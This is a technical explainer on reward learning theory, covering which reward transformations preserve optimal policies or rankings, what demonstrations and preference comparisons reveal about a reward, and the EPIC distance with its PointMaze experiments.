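Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the robot learns a reward that ranks them A, C, B. As long as the robot can reach A, it goes there under either reward. If something blocks the way to A, the learned reward leads the robot to C, the user's least preferred state.

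Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes that preserve the set of optimal policies in a given environment and call them optimality-preserving transformations. Write $\bar R_2(s,a)$ for the average reward of action $a$ in state $s$ under $R_2$. A change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ belongs to this class if one can give each state a number $\Psi(s)$ so that every action satisfies

$$\bar R_2(s,a) \le \Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(S')\big],$$

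where $S'$ is the random next state. The two sides must be equal for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$ and for no others. To build such an $R_2$, one can choose any value $\Psi(s)$ for each state. Each optimal action then gets whatever average reward makes the two sides equal, and every other action gets something lower. How much lower is free, which is why the order of the suboptimal actions can change. The construction works because only the optimal values under $R_2$ satisfy these conditions, so $\Psi$ must be those values, and the actions that attain them are the same as before.

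Agreement about the best policy is enough only if training finds that policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often doesn't, so it may be wiser to preserve the ranking of all policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) later identified which changes to a reward preserve that ranking. If there are finitely many states and actions and every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution.

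Intuitively, these three changes are enough because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the average rewards of all the actions in all the states. Each weight measures how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Two such sums rank every policy in the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the multiple and shaping for the constant, while S'-redistribution leaves the average rewards unchanged. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* states that shaping has to use the environment's discount factor and S'-redistribution its transition probabilities.

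| What stays the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies in one environment | Optimality-preserving transformations | Discount factor, transition probabilities and optimal actions |
| Ranking of all policies in one environment | Shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution | Discount factor and transition probabilities |
| Optimal policies in every environment | Shaping and positive scaling | Discount factor |

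The changes in each row include those in the row below. The changes in the last row are safe for any reward, but two particular rewards can happen to have the same optimal behaviour in every environment without being related by one of these changes. Suppose one action earns 3 and two others earn 2 and 1, regardless of the state or what happens next. Changing the 2 to 1.5 is neither shaping nor scaling, but the first action remains optimal everywhere.

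These distinctions also limit what a developer can learn by watching someone act. If the demonstrator always acts optimally and takes every optimal action some of the time, the data determine the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the action's value under optimal play. This demonstrator makes mistakes, which, as with raters, carry information about the sizes of the differences in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that when $\beta$ is known, such behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that a method that correctly assumes this kind of behaviour therefore learns the right ranking of all policies.

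### Keeping only the order of the step rewards

Any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards preserves the best answer to each prompt in the chat task, but it may not preserve the best policy in a task with several steps. Suppose one route earns 3 on each of two steps and another earns 5 and then 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first route is better because its return is $3 + 2.7 = 5.7$ and the second's is 5. Squaring the step rewards keeps them in the same order, since 0, 3 and 5 become 0, 9 and 25. But the second route is now better, with a return of 25 against $9 + 8.1 = 17.1$ for the first.

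Chance can cause the same reversal in a single step. A guaranteed reward of 3 is better than an even chance of 5 or 0, which averages 2.5. If the rewards are squared, the guaranteed reward becomes 9 and the gamble averages 12.5, so the gamble is now better. The optimal policy depends on sums and averages of rewards, and an increasing transformation can change the order of both. In some environments the order stays the same, for example if one route has a higher reward than the other at every step.

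### Using a learned reward in a different environment

Developers often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, such as when they train a robot in simulation and then deploy it in the real world. A reward that ranks every policy correctly in the first environment can rank some incorrectly in the second. In the table of crossings and falls, all three rewards have the same average when the robot falls 20% of the time. On a more slippery surface where it falls half the time, the move averages −1.5 under the original reward and 1.5 under the reversed reward, so a robot trained on the reversed reward would seek out a move it should avoid.

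Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities, and choose any number at all for each action in each state where the probabilities differ. Some S'-redistribution of the true reward in the first environment has exactly these numbers as its average rewards in the second. To give the crossing an average of 7 on the more slippery surface, for instance, one solves two equations for the reward $a$ of crossing and the reward $b$ of falling:

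$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0, \qquad 0.5a + 0.5b = 7.$$

The solution is about −4.7 for crossing and 18.7 for falling. Such a pair of equations always has a solution, because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other. The result covers all data that can be computed from action values, including the behaviour of optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

The theorem describes the worst case and sets no limit on the size of the rewards. If falls rose only from 20% to 21%, giving the move an average reward of 7 would take rewards of −140 and 560. If the learning method kept all rewards between −10 and 10, the same rise could change the move's average reward by at most 0.2. So with a limit on rewards, a small change in the dynamics does not have to cause a large error in the reward of each step, but demonstrations alone don't provide that limit.

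Data from a second environment can reduce the ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. If a developer knew that the move earned an average of 0 when 20% of attempts ended in a fall and −1.5 when 50% did, only the original rewards of 1 and −4 would fit.

The theorem also relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. Many researchers use rewards that depend only on the current state and the action. The crossing move then has the same reward whether or not the robot falls, so there is nothing to redistribute between the two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues note that action values identify such a reward completely. But choosing this form assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on what happens next, which may be false. In the example, the developer would learn a reward of 0 for the move and still use 0 on the more slippery surface, where the true average is −1.5. The developer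 could solve this by adding a separate state for the foot of the cliff and attaching the penalty to it, provided that the training data record when the robot is there.

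## Comparing whole courses of behaviour

Demonstrations are only one source from which a developer can learn a reward for a task with many steps. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons between short clips of a simulated robot or a video game instead. Besides picking the better clip, people could call the two equally good or say that they could not compare them. The model of their choices is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the return $G$ of each clip $\zeta$ in place of the reward of an answer:

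$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(\zeta_1) - G(\zeta_2)]\big).$$

Christiano and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ and added up the rewards in each clip without discounting. They did not assume they could reset the robot or the game to a chosen state, so the two clips generally began in different states, which makes people's choices harder to interpret. How much of the reward a developer can recover depends on where the clips begin, how long they are and what kind of mistakes people make.

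### Six kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues distinguish full trajectories from fragments. A *full trajectory* begins in one of the task's starting states and goes on forever. An episode that ends is treated as staying in a terminal state from then on, with zero reward. A *fragment* is a finite stretch of behaviour that can begin in any state. It may be a single step, or a single state with no steps.

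Their theorems cover six kinds of data, assuming unlimited samples and a known discount factor. In the table, "noisy" means people choose according to the formula above with a known $\beta$, and "noiseless" means they always choose the option with the higher return.

| Theorem | Data | Changes to the reward that stay free |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | Exact returns of full trajectories | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state |
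| 3.8 | Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
| 3.9 | Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential $k$ in every starting state |
| 3.10 | Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, and in some environments other increasing transformations that keep 0 at 0 |
| 3.11 | Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least positive scaling and the shaping allowed by 3.9 |
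| 3.12 | Preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | Exactly positive scaling and the shaping allowed by 3.9 |

In every row, the rewards of impossible steps can also take any value without affecting the comparisons. With full trajectories, so can the rewards of steps that no episode can reach.

The developer can learn from exact returns how much each trajectory earns in total, but not when. Suppose a robot earns 0 for entering a corridor and 10 for leaving it on the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 9. A reward of 9 for entering and 0 for leaving gives the same return, and shaping adjusts the rewards for the other steps into and out of the corridor to match. Exact returns are hard to get, even from automated judges. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), language models were 7 to 10 points more accurate when they compared behaviour than when they scored it.

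Noisy comparisons of fragments determine every reward exactly, because they include comparisons between one step and no step. The empty fragment has a return of 0, so if a share $p$ of raters prefer the step, its reward must be $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 73.1% means a reward of 1. This comparison seems hard to put to a rater, who would have to judge whether a moment of behaviour is better than none.

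With noisy comparisons of full trajectories, the developer can compare every trajectory with one reference trajectory and work out all the returns except the reference's own. This leaves one constant $k$, common to all returns. To see why it corresponds to shaping, take two rewards whose returns $G$ and $G'$ differ by $k$ on every full trajectory, and let $\zeta$ be some way of reaching state $s$ in $n$ steps. From $s$ onwards, the two returns must differ by

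$$\Phi(s) = \frac{k - [G(\zeta) - G'(\zeta)]}{\gamma^n},$$

whatever happens next. The rewards of a step from $s$ to $s'$ then differ by exactly $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Shaping preserves the optimal policies, so these comparisons are enough to find them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) draws the same conclusion, for raters who can see everything that happens.

How much noiseless comparisons reveal about a reward function depends on the environment. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a single state has two actions, which earn 1 and 1.9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the smaller reward twice is worth $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, the same as taking the larger one once. Raters call this a tie, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale unknown. In another example, one step earns a positive reward and every other step earns 0. Raters make the same choices whether that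 step is worth 1 or 100.

For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues list changes to the reward that never alter the comparisons, but they do not say exactly which other changes also leave them unaltered. They also leave open whether there is an environment where scaling is the only increasing transformation that keeps 0 at 0 and preserves the comparisons. Adding a third action that earns 0 to their own example produces such an environment. Earning 1.9 once and 0 ever after then ties with earning 1 twice and 0 ever after. Any reward that preserves this tie and the order of the actions has the form $a + bR$ with $b > 0$. Adding $a$ to every step of a task that never ends is a form of shaping, so in this environment only the changes listed in Theorem 3.11 preserve the comparisons. A complete answer for all environments still appears to be missing.

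### When the order is not enough

Suppose a robot can choose a safe action, which always leads to a middling outcome, or a gamble, which leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. The episode then ends. Two rewards put the outcomes in the same order:

| Reward | Best | Middling | Worst | Safe action | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | safe action |
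| $R_2$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | gamble |

Raters who never make mistakes make the same choices under both rewards, so the developer could not learn whether the robot should gamble even from unlimited comparisons of outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, although the order of the outcomes is the same in both cases.

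The developer could instead ask people to compare the middling outcome with gambles between the best and worst outcomes at different odds. Under $R_1$, a person prefers the gamble only if the chance of the best outcome is above 90%. Under $R_2$, the threshold is 10%. The point at which people switch gives the value of the middling outcome on a scale from worst to best. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility scale from choices between lotteries in this way, and Theorem 3.12 is a version of their result for rewards. This method needs no assumption about mistakes, but people have to judge gambles by their average return. They also have to judge the probabilities themselves, which a clip of one outcome does not show.

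*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes that a developer who can't get such data look for a choice that works acceptably for all the rewards that fit. This doesn't decide between the two actions in the example, because each loses 0.4 if it turns out to be the wrong one.

In a deterministic environment, the order of full trajectories is enough to identify an optimal policy. The robot's actions lead to one known trajectory, so the policy follows the best one from each starting state. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* trains policies directly on how often their behaviour wins comparisons. This ranks actions by their true values in deterministic environments, but it can favour an action with a lower average when outcomes are random. For example, a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome would win 60% of its comparisons with the safe action, even though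 under $R_1$ the gamble averages only 0.6 and the safe action earns 0.9.

The same difficulty arises in chat, because a language model serves many prompts and can't always tell which approach suits which prompt. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a model that has to use one strategy for three queries, each with three possible answers. Strategy A gives the best answer to two queries and the worst to the other, while strategy C gives the second-best answer every time. Standard RLHF in effect awards 2 points for a best answer and 1 for a second-best, so A wins by 4 points to 3. With the values in $R_1$, however, C is the better choice, because its answers are worth 2.7 in total and A's only 2. With the values in $R_2$, C's answers are worth only 0.3 in total, so A is the right choice.

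Zhao and colleagues prove that every method using only noiseless rankings has bad cases of this kind, where the best model it could have produced is better than the one it does produce by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) likewise argues that rankings contain no information about how people would trade a better answer to one prompt against a worse answer to another. The developer needs to know the sizes of the gaps between answers to the same prompt. The unknown per-prompt constants don't affect the comparison between models, because they add the same amount to every model's average.

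### What mistakes add

Fallible raters' choices can reveal the sizes of the gaps in reward between outcomes. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, 52.5% of them prefer the best outcome to the middling one under $R_1$, where the gap is 0.1, and 71.1% do under $R_2$, where the gap is 0.9. With enough labels, the developer can tell which reward is right.

The developer can infer the size of the gap from raters' choices only because raters make more mistakes when the gap is smaller. If they chose the worse outcome 10% of the time regardless of the gap, their choices would split 90 to 10 under both rewards, and the developer would learn only the order of the outcomes.

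The developer also has to know the curve that turns gaps in reward into probabilities. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an example in which 70% of raters prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one, 80% prefer the middle one to the worst, and 90.3% prefer the best to the worst. A logistic curve fits these figures if the outcomes have rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but a curve made of straight segments fits them equally well if the rewards are 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

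The robot now chooses between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. (The printed proof swaps these two probabilities.) The gamble averages −0.024 with the logistic values and 0.005 with the others, while the middle outcome is worth 0 with both, so the developer can't tell which action is better despite knowing every choice probability exactly. But the two curves disagree only if the chance of the best outcome is between 60% and 62%. If the developer knew only the order of the outcomes, the right choice would be uncertain at any odds.

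Other forms of noise cause more trouble. Zhao and colleagues state that their negative result also holds for Bradley–Terry noise with "linear scores". If this means that an answer's strength is its value, rather than the exponential of its value, choice frequencies determine only the ratios between the values of answers to the same query. Multiplying all the values for one query by 10 would leave the frequencies unchanged but could change which strategy is best overall.

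### Clips of equal length

Noisy comparisons of clips do not always determine the reward function completely, though Theorem 3.8 might suggest that they do. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length, and such comparisons can fail to detect a change in the reward that reverses which behaviour is best.

Suppose a robot can leave a room, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which earns 0, so it should leave at once. If we add 0.5 to the reward of every step, leaving still earns 1 more than waiting in one-step clips, so 73.1% of raters still prefer it. Longer clips do not reveal the change either if the robot takes the same number of steps in each, because every total rises by the same amount. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving is now worth 1.5 and waiting forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$, so a robot trained on this reward would never leave.

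Theorem 3.8 does not contradict this, because it assumes that people also compare clips of different lengths. Under the original reward, raters are indifferent between a clip of waiting for one step and a clip with no steps. After the addition, 62.2% prefer the clip of waiting. Comparisons of full trajectories also reveal the change, since the share of raters who prefer leaving at once to waiting forever drops from 73.1% to 2.9%.

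Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in grid tasks that ended at a goal. Rewards learned from equal-length segments performed catastrophically until the researchers added a correction. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks. When a simulated robot fell, it received a penalty and kept going, rather than ending the episode. They did this so that the endings wouldn't reveal information about the task, but it also made adding a constant to the reward at every step harmless.

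Another solution is to let clips run past the end of an episode and fix the reward there at 0, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests. In the example, a two-step clip could then show the robot leaving, followed by a step after the episode has ended. Under the original reward, 73.1% of raters prefer this clip to one of the robot waiting twice. After the constant is added, only 63.4% do, so the developer can detect the change. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added pairs of segments that help to determine the constant, and the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often on all its datasets.

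Knox and colleagues point out that one-step clips contain no information about the discount factor, so the developer has to get it from elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues found that on robot tasks, getting the same results would have taken many more comparisons of single frames than of clips. They also found that people took a while to understand even very short clips. Skalse and colleagues left the general effect of limits on clip length for future work.

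### Judging decisions instead of rewards

All these results assume that people compare the rewards collected during each clip, which Knox and colleagues doubt. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, yet most people would probably prefer it.

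They propose that people compare *regret* instead. The regret of a step is the best return available from the state minus the best return still available after choosing the action. It measures how much return the decision gave up, excluding luck. Under the original reward for the room, leaving has a regret of 0 and waiting for one step has a regret of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. After 0.5 is added per step, waiting has a regret of 0 and leaving has a regret of 3.5. Even one-step clips now reveal the change, because the share of raters who prefer leaving falls from 52.5% to 2.9%.

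Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, comparisons of all segments of a given length determine the set of optimal policies, even if people never make mistakes. In the gambling example, people would prefer the better decision whether or not the gamble paid off. But to judge by regret, people have to know what the best decision was, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. In a delivery game on a grid, regret predicted online workers' choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned using regret tended to produce better policies. This is encouraging, but the game was simple and had no randomness.

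### Starting states and prompts

Noisy comparisons of full trajectories determine their returns up to a single constant added to all of them, because people compare trajectories from different starting states. Suppose two trajectories from start X have returns of 5 and 3, and two from start Y have returns of 4 and 1. If we subtract 3 from both returns at Y, the gap at X is still 2 and the gap at Y is still 3. But the best trajectory from X now leads the best one from Y by 4 instead of 1, so the share of raters who prefer it rises from 73.1% to 98.2%.

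If people never compared trajectories from X with trajectories from Y, the subtraction would not change any of their comparisons. The argument for Theorem 3.9 still works with a separate $k$ for each starting state, so same-start comparisons determine the reward up to potential shaping, where the potential at each starting state can take any value. In chat, each prompt is a starting state and each answer is a full trajectory, so this freedom is the per-prompt shift. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) relies on the difference between same-start and cross-start comparisons in a result on when comparisons narrow down a reward further than other feedback. The result requires at least two starting states and an ordering between them that same-start data do not imply.

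In principle, a single well-measured comparison between X and Y would replace their two constants with one, but only if people judged the returns themselves. Potential shaping changes the value of a state and the values of all its actions by the same amount, so it doesn't affect regret. The best trajectories from X and Y both have a regret of 0, so raters who judged by regret would split evenly between them, whatever their returns. Someone asked to compare a poem with a program may well judge how good each is for its own prompt, and then even comparisons between prompts would leave the per-prompt constants undetermined.

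## Measuring the distance between rewards in a maze task with EPIC

To measure how close a learned reward is to the true one, researchers can test the learning method in a simulation whose reward they wrote themselves and compare the two rewards. The comparison should ignore potential shaping and positive scaling. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance for this purpose, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

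### Subtracting rewards and training policies

The average absolute difference between two rewards over many steps is a poor measure of whether they lead to the same behaviour, because it depends on their scale. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. Doubling the reward changes it by 10 at the goal but doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the robot gets only 0.01 for reaching the goal, that reward and its negative differ by just 0.02 there, but a robot trained on the negative would avoid the goal.

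Before EPIC, researchers usually trained a policy on the learned reward and watched what it did, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. If the policy does badly, researchers can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the training failed to find a good policy for a correct reward. Even if the policy does well, the reward may fail in another environment, as with Path and Cliff. Training a policy for every candidate reward is also slow.

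EPIC compares the reward functions directly. It is a pseudometric, which means the distance from a reward to itself is zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third reward is never shorter than the direct distance. Unlike a true metric, a pseudometric allows different rewards to be at distance zero, so a reward and its shaped version can be zero apart.

The rule about detours, known as the triangle inequality, is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate. A researcher can build a stand-in that is easier to evaluate and check once that it is within 0.05 of the true reward. Any learned reward within 0.10 of the stand-in is then within 0.15 of the true reward.

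### Cancelling the shaping

EPIC first replaces each reward by a canonical form, which is the same for all its shaped versions:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from a distribution over states that the researcher chooses, and $A$ is a draw from a distribution over actions. The three expectations are the average rewards of steps that start in $s'$, steps that start in $s$, and all steps.

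To see why shaping cancels, add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every reward and write $\bar\Phi$ for the average potential. The four terms of the formula change by

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\bar\Phi - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[\gamma\bar\Phi - \Phi(s)\big] - \gamma\big[\gamma\bar\Phi - \bar\Phi\big] = 0.$$

The second term removes the potential of the next state, and the third removes the potential of the current state. Together they leave $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\bar\Phi$, which is the same for every step and is removed by the fourth term.

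Suppose a robot can be in a hall or a kitchen, and at each step it either stays put or changes rooms. It earns 4 for going from the hall to the kitchen and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward depends only on the rooms the robot is in before and after the step, so we can leave the action out of the formula, a simplification that *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) also uses. An engineer makes version 1 by shaping the reward with a potential of 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. For version 2, the engineer doubles the original reward and then shapes it with a potential of 10 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen.

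| Move | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Canonical form of original and version 1 | Canonical form of version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall → hall | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Hall → kitchen | 4 | 13 | −2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Kitchen → hall | 0 | −10 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Kitchen → kitchen | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

In version 1, steps that start in the hall earn 6.5 on average, steps that start in the kitchen earn −5.5, and all steps together average 0.5. The canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore

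$$13 + 0.9 \times (-5.5) - 6.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.1.$$

The same calculation for the original reward is $4 + 0.9 \times 0 - 2 - 0.9 \times 1 = 1.1$.

### Removing shift and scale

The canonical forms of versions 1 and 2 still differ by a factor of 2. EPIC removes this factor with the Pearson correlation $\rho$, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line and does not change if we add a constant to either list or multiply it by a positive number. The distance is

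$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards. The distance is 0 if they agree up to shift and scale, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Versions 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. If we had skipped the canonical form, their correlation would have been −0.83, and we would have taken them for near opposites.

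A reward of 4 for staying in the kitchen really is different from the original. Its canonical values, in the order of the table, are −0.9, 0.9, −2.9 and 2.9. Their correlation with the original's canonical values is −0.38, so the distance is 0.83. On the three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between Sparse and Dense and 0.27 between Path and Cliff.

The correlation also depends on the *coverage distribution*, a probability distribution that sets how much each step counts. In the two rooms, all four moves counted equally. In larger tasks, researchers usually run a policy and sample the steps it takes. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples for the correlation and another 32,768 for the averages in the canonical form. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that some shaping can remain if the sample lacks many of the steps needed for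 the averages.

The canonical form pairs states at random, so it also uses the reward for impossible steps, such as a jump through a wall. Gleave and colleagues accept this because such a step may become possible in another environment. However, a learned reward is not trained on these steps, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) shows that its inaccurate values for them can make EPIC ineffective.

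### How much return a small distance protects

The *regret* of using a learned reward is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. This is the loss from a whole policy, whereas the regret that Knox and colleagues use belongs to a single decision. For finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R),$$

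where $R$ is the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned one and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. $K$ measures how well that distribution covers the steps that matter. At any time, neither of the two optimal policies may take a step with more than $K$ times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If a policy relies on a step that the distribution leaves out, no finite $K$ exists and the bound gives no protection.

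The number 16 is the product of three factors in the proof. EPIC equals half the root-mean-square difference between the canonical rewards after both are scaled to the same size, which contributes a factor of 2. Differences between the two rewards can cause errors in our estimate of either optimal policy's return, which contributes another 2. The canonical form can be up to four times as large as the original reward, which contributes the remaining 4.

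In the two rooms, each move has a coverage of one quarter, and the best policy makes one particular move with certainty at each step, so $K = 4$. The original reward has a root-mean-square size of 2, so the bound on regret is $16 \times 4 \times 2 / 0.1 = 1280$ times the distance. But a robot that starts in the hall and changes rooms at every step has a total return of only $4/(1-0.81) \approx 21$. At a distance of 0.02 the bound is about 26, which is more than the robot's entire return, and it rules out losing everything only when the distance is below about 0.016. The bound shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to guarantee low regret for a typical learned reward. Later work on distances that use the environment's dynamics criticises it further.

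With continuous states, even this requires another assumption. An optimal policy may follow a single path that has zero probability under a continuous coverage distribution, so the reward along that path could change without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward does not change abruptly between neighbouring steps.

EPIC distance gives no matching lower bound on regret. If the robot moves to a random state whatever action it takes, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is zero even for a reward at distance 1 from the true reward.

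### Four learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulation in which a small mass has to move around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by four methods, using artificial data generated from the true reward:

- Regression fits the reward directly to the true numbers.
- Preference learning fits it to comparisons of short trajectories, following Christiano and colleagues.
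- State-only adversarial learning starts from an expert's demonstrations. One network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from that of a policy in training, the policy learns to fool it, and the network yields a reward that depends only on the state.
- State-action adversarial learning works in the same way, but its reward can also depend on the action.

They measured each reward's distance from the true reward with three coverage distributions: one from random actions, one from an expert policy, and one from a mixture that switched between the two with a 5% chance at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A policy trained in the original maze runs into the moved wall, so only the reward carries over to the changed maze. The returns in the table are scored with the true reward and averaged over nine training runs.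 Values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
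| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Apart from Mirage, which the researchers built by hand, the rewards fall into two groups. Those learned by regression and from preferences are within 0.1 of the true reward and lead to good policies in both mazes, while the adversarial rewards are at least 0.4 away and lead to poor policies. The four learned rewards rank in the same order of distance under all three coverage distributions. Regret also fell as the distance fell during reward training.

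The experiment also shows how the rollout method can go wrong. The adversarial methods trained policies alongside their rewards, and those policies did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Anyone who judged the rewards by those policies would have approved of both. Only training new policies from scratch revealed the problem. In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward did better than policies trained on the true reward, by more than the margin of error. The preference reward can't be more accurate than the true reward, so the difference must come from the training.

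The EPIC distance correctly separated two good rewards from two bad ones, with a wide gap between the groups. Within the good group, the preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was, but it produced better policies in the changed maze. Four learned rewards in one maze are too few to show that EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality.

### Two rival measures

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler measures of their own. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns of many episodes under the two rewards. This works if all episodes begin in the same state, because shaping then adds the same constant to every return, but it can fail badly when the starting state varies.

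Suppose two episodes begin at X and two at Y. One reward gives returns of 1 and 2 from each start, and the other gives 2 and 1, so the correlation between their returns is −1. If shaping raises every return from X by 100 under both rewards, they still rank the episodes from each start in opposite orders, but the correlation is now above 0.999. In a task where a mass moves along a line, the ERC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56, while the EPIC distance was less than 0.001.

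Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) finds the smallest numerical difference between the second reward and any scaled and shaped version of the first. Varying both rewards would always give zero, because any reward can be scaled down to almost nothing, so NPEC varies only the first. It then divides the result by the second reward's distance from a reward of zero everywhere. The measure can depend on which reward comes first, so it isn't a pseudometric. Researchers also have to search for the nearest version by gradient descent, which may stop too early. For the same two equivalent rewards on the line, NPEC gave 0.58.

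NPEC and ERC were more sensitive to coverage than EPIC. Under random behaviour, NPEC placed the state-only adversarial reward 96 times as far from the truth as the preference reward, but under expert behaviour only twice as far. The ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 for ERC, and from about 8 to 5 for EPIC. EPIC was also quick to estimate. For 25 comparisons in the task on the line, a rough EPIC estimate took 17 seconds, while NPEC took over eight hours and had much wider error margins. Training policies instead took about four hours.

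For a simulated one-legged robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for backflips. ERC did better here, giving smaller distances when the two rewards favoured moving in the same direction.

### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to produce misleadingly low distances. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches that state, and the expert reaches it even less often. With random coverage, Mirage's distance is 0.017, which makes it look better than the regression reward. With expert coverage, it is indistinguishable from the true reward. The mixture of expert and random actions does reach the far side, because the expert takes the robot around the wall and the random actions then move it off course.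 With this coverage, Mirage's distance rises to 0.397.

Policies trained on Mirage are among the worst in the table. This is consistent with the regret bound, whose coverage condition fails because a policy that is optimal for Mirage spends its time where random and expert behaviour almost never go. Gleave and colleagues point out that every test that treats a reward as a black box, including the rollout method, only measures the reward on the steps it visits. Because training searches for high rewards, it is likely to find an error of this kind, while a fixed coverage distribution is not. This is a serious weakness of measuring distance alone for any reward that will be optimised hard. The mixture worked here only because it happened to reach the right place, and a researcher with an unfamiliar reward wouldn't know where to look.

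Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined random behaviour to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, about what an unrelated reward would get, and Mirage's was nearly zero. The figures in their appendix show that the order of the four learned rewards changed under two of the four deliberately bad distributions they tried, although they count only one in the text.

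### Reward code and image-based rewards

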